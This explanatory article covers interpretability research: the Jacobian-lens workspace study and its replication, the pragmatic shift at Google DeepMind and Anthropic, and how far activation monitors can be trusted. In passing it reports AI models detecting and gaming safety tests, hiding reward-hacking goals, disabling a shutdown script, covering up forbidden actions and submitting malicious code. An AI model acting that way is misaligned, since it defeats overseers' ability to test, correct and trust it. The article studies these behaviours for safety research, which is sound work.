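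### Does it work in other models?

Nanda and two colleagues repeated parts of the study on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and concluded that they had replicated its core claims. The individual results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
| --- | --- |
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Hidden steps in translation | Replicated |
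| Hidden steps in two-step questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the step |
| Planned rhymes and silent arithmetic | Failed |

The fourth result matters most. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might first find "France" and then "Paris", or it might combine a general sense of Frenchness with "capital city" and reach "Paris" in one step. If it takes one step, swapping the country should have no advantage over swapping the capital at any depth. Claude passed this test and Qwen didn't. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and that mistakes or Qwen's weaker abilities may explain the failures with rhymes and arithmetic. That's plausible, but for now the best evidence that these steps are real comes from Claude.

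Nanda is nonetheless persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens can partly read it, but takes no firm position on whether this memory resembles a global workspace. A new example came from Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared when the model read ambiguous sentences. When the researchers pushed the activations away from them, the model missed a pun more often.

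Researchers also dispute how sharply the layers divide into stages. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens directions fall into three blocks: an early one, a long middle one that is the proposed workspace, and a short one that prepares the output. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel discusses another researcher's early analysis of several open models, which found no such sharp division. Hoel warns that it isn't an exact replication. But Nanda's group also found blurrier blocks in Qwen, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle, and Gurnee and colleagues say that some models change more gradually and that their own sampling of layers exaggerates the sharpness. Language models in general therefore probably don't have three clearly separate stages. The swaps don't depend on such stages, since a shared memory could have vague boundaries.

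### What would one expect without the theory?

Hoel's main objection is that the study couldn't have refuted the theory. To test a theory of consciousness, researchers compare its predictions with some independent sign of consciousness, usually a report. If the theory identifies consciousness with whatever can be reported, the predictions and the reports can never differ. The lens selects activations by their effect on the model's output, so we learn little from finding that the model can report them.

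The objection is right about report but overstated for the other results. A model could use one set of representations to talk about a language and another to reason about it, just as it can count the characters in a line without putting the number in the J-space. It was therefore an open question whether the directions that drive speech would also carry the hidden steps of reasoning. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space is at more risk of circularity, because Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could *define* a task as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space.

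Even if a test could have failed, its result may have an explanation that doesn't involve a workspace. In the middle layers, the feed-forward networks amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign of broadcasting. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, suggest another explanation in Anthropic's collection *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They point out that a method that searches for directions with large effects on later output should be expected to find influential ones.

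They distinguish three claims. The first is that a model has some representations it can report and reason with. The second is that these representations form a single stream, with shared rules for what enters it and what it affects. The third is that this stream is a workspace in the full sense, connecting specialised modules. They consider the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive but inconclusive for the second, and they think the study doesn't show the modules that the traditional theory describes.

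Nanda's explanation requires even fewer assumptions. If many parts of a network use the concept "basketball", it is efficient for them all to represent it with the same direction, much as programmers agree on a standard format for data. A part that exchanges information with only one other part doesn't need the shared direction. This would explain why the same swap changes several answers, and why a model can continue a Spanish passage or break a line without using the shared format. Workspace theory gave Anthropic's researchers the idea for these experiments, but an engineer who had never heard of it could have predicted many of the results.

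The two accounts differ more over competition. A workspace with very limited room would give one thought a reason to shut out another, while a standard format gives no particular reason for this. So far the evidence for competition is modest. Unrelated words do drop out of the J-space as a list goes on, but the model could hold two concepts at once, and a second task made its arithmetic only moderately worse. A much stronger conflict between two demanding tasks, like the one psychologists find in people, would be harder to explain without the workspace theory.

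### Does this show that Claude has experiences?

Gurnee and colleagues study what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, action and report. Block distinguished it from phenomenal consciousness, or what it feels like to be in a certain state. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to describe its stream of consciousness. Removing part of the J-space made its descriptions flat and mechanical, but the same thing happened when it described how another person felt on opening an unexpected letter. The ablation therefore affects how the model writes about experience in general, and doesn't show whether the model has experiences itself.

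Researchers who accept the results still disagree about what they imply about consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that anything will be left to explain once scientists fully understand access. Butlin and colleagues consider the study the most significant evidence of consciousness so far from research on the insides of language models, but they remain very uncertain, partly because experience may require a living body. Under integrated information theory, whether Claude is conscious would depend on the physical chips that run it, so no experiment on the J-space could settle the question.

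## What can be done with language models without such a theory?

Researchers can use the Jacobian lens on Claude without settling whether it has a global workspace. To find out why a model behaved strangely, they can read the lens's list of words, guess at a cause and test the guess. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards this kind of work because they think partial understanding is enough if it solves a specific problem.

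### Google DeepMind's change of plan

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explained their Google DeepMind team's new direction. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but now chooses problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on them.

Part of the reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to make them rebuild a model's activations more accurately from a given number of features. But nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features became useful, so the team learned little from better scores. Newer models also made the old goal harder, because a model may now write thousands of tokens on one task, run other programs and react to the results. A circuit that explains a single token covers very little of that.

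The models had also become more worth studying. Some now recognise when researchers are testing them, or resist being shut down, so researchers can study such behaviour directly. The team thinks AI as generally capable as people could plausibly arrive within two to five years, and it particularly values work that would produce useful results by then.

The team checks its progress with "proxy tasks", measurable stand-ins for the real aim. One of its examples comes from Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2025 trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four groups to find it. The goal was to get high scores from the flawed scoring systems used in training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Three groups found the goal, but the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. The successful groups had both the model's activations and its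 training data, so the result doesn't show how much the activations helped.

Nanda and colleagues call reverse-engineering one bet among several. They don't want everyone to abandon it, but they say researchers should have to show that it works on the same kinds of task.

### Anthropic's reasons

A year later, Lindsey gave reasons for Anthropic's shift that were more closely tied to recent events. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did this and what in its situation led to the decision, which are natural questions for interpretability researchers.

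Lindsey also expects that reading a model's output and written reasoning will reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads activations might catch what the text leaves out. However, Anthropic does not yet consider such monitors reliable enough to be a main safeguard, according to 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese summary of Lindsey's statement.

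Anthropic's team still does basic science, but it now describes models at several levels of abstraction. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* distinguishes finding the variables a model uses from finding the algorithm that computes them. The Jacobian lens finds variables, which is enough for many investigations. For example, it can show that a model represents the number 21 halfway through a sum without showing how the model computed it.

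### How anaesthesia became reliable

Doctors have used general anaesthesia since the 1840s, and scientists still can't fully explain how it makes people unconscious. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently noticed that the more easily a substance dissolves in olive oil, the smaller the dose needed. This causal heuristic predicted the strength of many drugs without explaining what they did in the brain. Researchers have since found that many anaesthetics act on particular proteins, including receptors for the brain chemical GABA, but they disagree about how those effects cause unconsciousness.

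Anaesthesia became reliable largely through measurement. In the 1960s, Edmond Eger and colleagues defined the minimum alveolar concentration, or MAC, as the concentration of a gas in the lungs at which half of patients don't move when a surgeon cuts the skin. For sevoflurane, a common modern anaesthetic, it is about 2%. For nitrous oxide it is about 104%, which is impossible at normal air pressure. But doctors can combine gases, because their effects roughly add up:

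total dose = concentration₁ / MAC₁ + concentration₂ / MAC₂

With 1% sevoflurane and 52% nitrous oxide, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as with 2% sevoflurane alone. At a total of about 1.3, roughly 95% of patients lie still.

From the 1980s, hospitals also adopted devices that continuously measure the oxygen in a patient's blood and the carbon dioxide in their breath, so that the anaesthetist can act before a problem becomes fatal. Around 1950, Henry Beecher and Donald Todd found that anaesthesia was the main cause of death for about 1 in 2,700 surgical patients in ten American hospitals. A study of American records from 1999 to 2005 found about 8 anaesthesia-related deaths per million surgical hospital stays. The two studies counted deaths differently, but that can explain only a small part of the improvement.

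People can use something safely long before they can explain it, if they can measure the result and catch and correct problems in time. Anaesthetists also had an advantage that AI researchers lack. Human bodies worked much the same in 2005 as in 1950, so what doctors learned from one generation of patients applied to the next.

### When the simple method wins

When Anthropic ran its existing safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Lindsey's team found a direction in its activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

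The researchers got the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although many groups had worked on them for years, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the case to argue for testing simple methods first. The case was still a success for working with a model's internals, because it is hard to write a test realistic enough to go undetected by a model that checks for signs of testing. The 8% should be read with care, though, because changing activations can have side effects, which might have caused some of the extra misbehaviour.

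Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2025, called AxBench, on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. One test measured how well each method detected whether a text contained a given concept. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, sparse autoencoders scored about 0.70, and the simple difference of averages that researchers often use for steering scored about 0.94. The other test measured how well each method made the model write about a concept while still following instructions and writing fluently. On a scale from 0 to 2, the autoencoders scored about 0.17, the difference of averages about 0.24, and asking the model in the prompt about 0.89.

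Dana Arad and colleagues later found that autoencoders steered language models two to three times better when researchers chose features by their effect on the output instead of by the texts that activate them. Part of the poor result therefore came from how researchers had chosen features. But a threefold improvement would raise 0.17 only to 0.51, still well short of 0.89.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without its activations. Google DeepMind's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the apparent self-preservation came from confusion, because Gemini had instructions both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

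More complicated tools are better for finding things nobody thought to look for. A researcher can browse the active features of a sparse autoencoder and notice a surprising one, whereas calculating a difference of averages requires choosing a concept and collecting examples of it first. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person, which helps explain when models make facts up.

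### Investigating unwanted behaviour

Researchers usually begin an investigation by reading what the model wrote. They then form several explanations and test them by rerunning the model with one detail of the situation changed at a time. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. It might have done so only because it thought nobody real was involved. Researchers can test this explanation by replaying the situation with a clear statement that the target is a real person. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has recently put much of its effort into investigating unwanted behaviour, including this incident.

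Researchers use a model's activations when the text doesn't answer their question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into ordinary prose. One copy of the model writes a description of the activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out important information should score badly.

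Anthropic used this tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with simpler tools.

The descriptions can still be wrong, because the training only requires them to be useful for the reconstruction, not true or even readable. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda similarly expects the Jacobian lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations, but to miss some important things and raise false alarms. Long transcripts are also a practical difficulty, because an ordinary sparse autoencoder gives a separate list of features for every token. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026)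 describes a version that addresses this by averaging over a whole turn of the conversation.

### Will it work on the next model?

Anaesthetists' olive-oil rule eventually failed. In the 1990s, Donald Koblin, Eger and colleagues described compounds that dissolve well in oil, and so should have been anaesthetics, but did not stop animals from moving. Nobody could have known where the rule would fail without understanding the mechanism or testing the compounds.

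Language models change much faster than the list of anaesthetics. The pragmatic approach succeeded with Sonnet 4.5, but it failed at first, when tests that had worked on earlier models stopped working on a new one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, strategies that had worked on artificially simple models also failed on real language models. Google DeepMind's team had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would work better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar kinds of text, but they mostly didn't.

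A monitor that raises no alarm can also be falsely reassuring. Anaesthetists watch for movement as a sign that a patient is waking up, but many operations require a drug that paralyses the muscles. An audit in Britain and Ireland, published in 2014, found that patients reported being awake during about 1 in 8,000 general anaesthetics with such a drug, compared with 1 in 136,000 without one.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the monitor's quality. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful hidden goal, and a monitor detects such goals 90% of the time, with false alarms on 1% of harmless models. If the monitor finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal is

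(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 1.1%

If the monitor detects only 30% of hidden goals in the next model and again raises no alert, there is still a 7.3% chance that the model has a hidden goal. The developer would see no difference between the two cases. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model thinks something like "I should lie now". Such a detector would do well on easy tests but miss more careful deception.

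A list of the parts that researchers have found also cannot show that nothing else matters. If researchers remove every feature they have linked to deception, they still can't tell whether the model has others they haven't found. Backup components make this harder, because they can take over when other components are removed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the related point that developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour because they don't understand the mechanisms inside their models.

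### Does measuring progress get in the way of understanding?

Some critics think the pragmatic approach will prevent researchers from ever filling these gaps. One commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller improvements.

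*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the two aims don't coexist for long. If a method has to score higher than simpler ones, researchers will keep whatever raises the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The post also argues that natural language autoencoders fail at both aims, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the program that writes the descriptions may invent thoughts the model never had.

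This is a real danger, but it depends on the score. A team can't find a hidden goal without learning something true about the model. Google DeepMind's researchers say they learned little about whether autoencoders worked until they tried them on practical tasks. They accept that undirected research sometimes leads to larger breakthroughs and want part of the field to continue it, but they disagree among themselves about how much to do. Learning mechanics, as supporters call the physicists' approach to training, is this slower kind of research.

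### Retesting, second opinions and automated research

Pragmatic researchers answer the worry about new models by retesting their tools on each one. They can train a known flaw into a copy of the new model and see whether the monitor finds it. This works only for flaws researchers have thought of, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops naturally. Researchers can also improve the tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some text positions had been adding noise to the Jacobian lens, and their corrected version showed a model's intermediate steps more reliably.

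Using several methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If two methods each miss 20% of problems independently, together they miss only 4%. But if both can detect only what a model represents as a simple direction, they may miss the same problems, and together they could still miss 20%. A monitor that reads activations and a person who reads the transcript are more likely to make different mistakes than two tools trained on the same activations.

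AI agents may also be able to test far more explanations than people could. Cammarata is counting on this in the work on neurons at Goodfire, and Anthropic's agents have made early progress in locating components involved in misaligned behaviour, according to 新浪网. But more tests also produce more false discoveries. If agents test 10,000 wrong explanations and the test accepts 5% of wrong ones, about 500 will pass.

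In 2009, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found "activity" in the fish's brain because it tested many spots without allowing for chance results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against definite alternatives. Agents could do all of this routinely, but only if researchers require it.

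### What kind of assurance can anyone have?

Pragmatic researchers hope to lower the risk, but most don't promise to eliminate it. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda doubting that interpretability can provide the "robust guarantees" some people want.

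Testing can provide a statistical assurance instead. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent tests, then with 95% confidence its failure rate is below about

3 / *n*

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both, but Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently in tests than in real use.

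Researchers who still pursue reverse-engineering want to cover the cases that tests miss. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, says this work targets the worst case and estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers are doing it. If they could account for everything that affects a model's decision, they could predict what it would do in a new situation, but nobody can give such a full account for a large model.

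There may be a middle ground between random testing and a full theory. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center tried to estimate how often small transformers would produce outputs too rare to appear in ordinary random tests. One method searched for inputs that made the rare output likely, then adjusted the estimate to account for the search. Another extrapolated from the model's usual activations to extreme values. Both methods beat random testing, and the search method did best. But the transformers had at most four layers, and Wu and Hilton had specified exactly how likely each input was, which nobody can do for the questions people will ask a chatbot.
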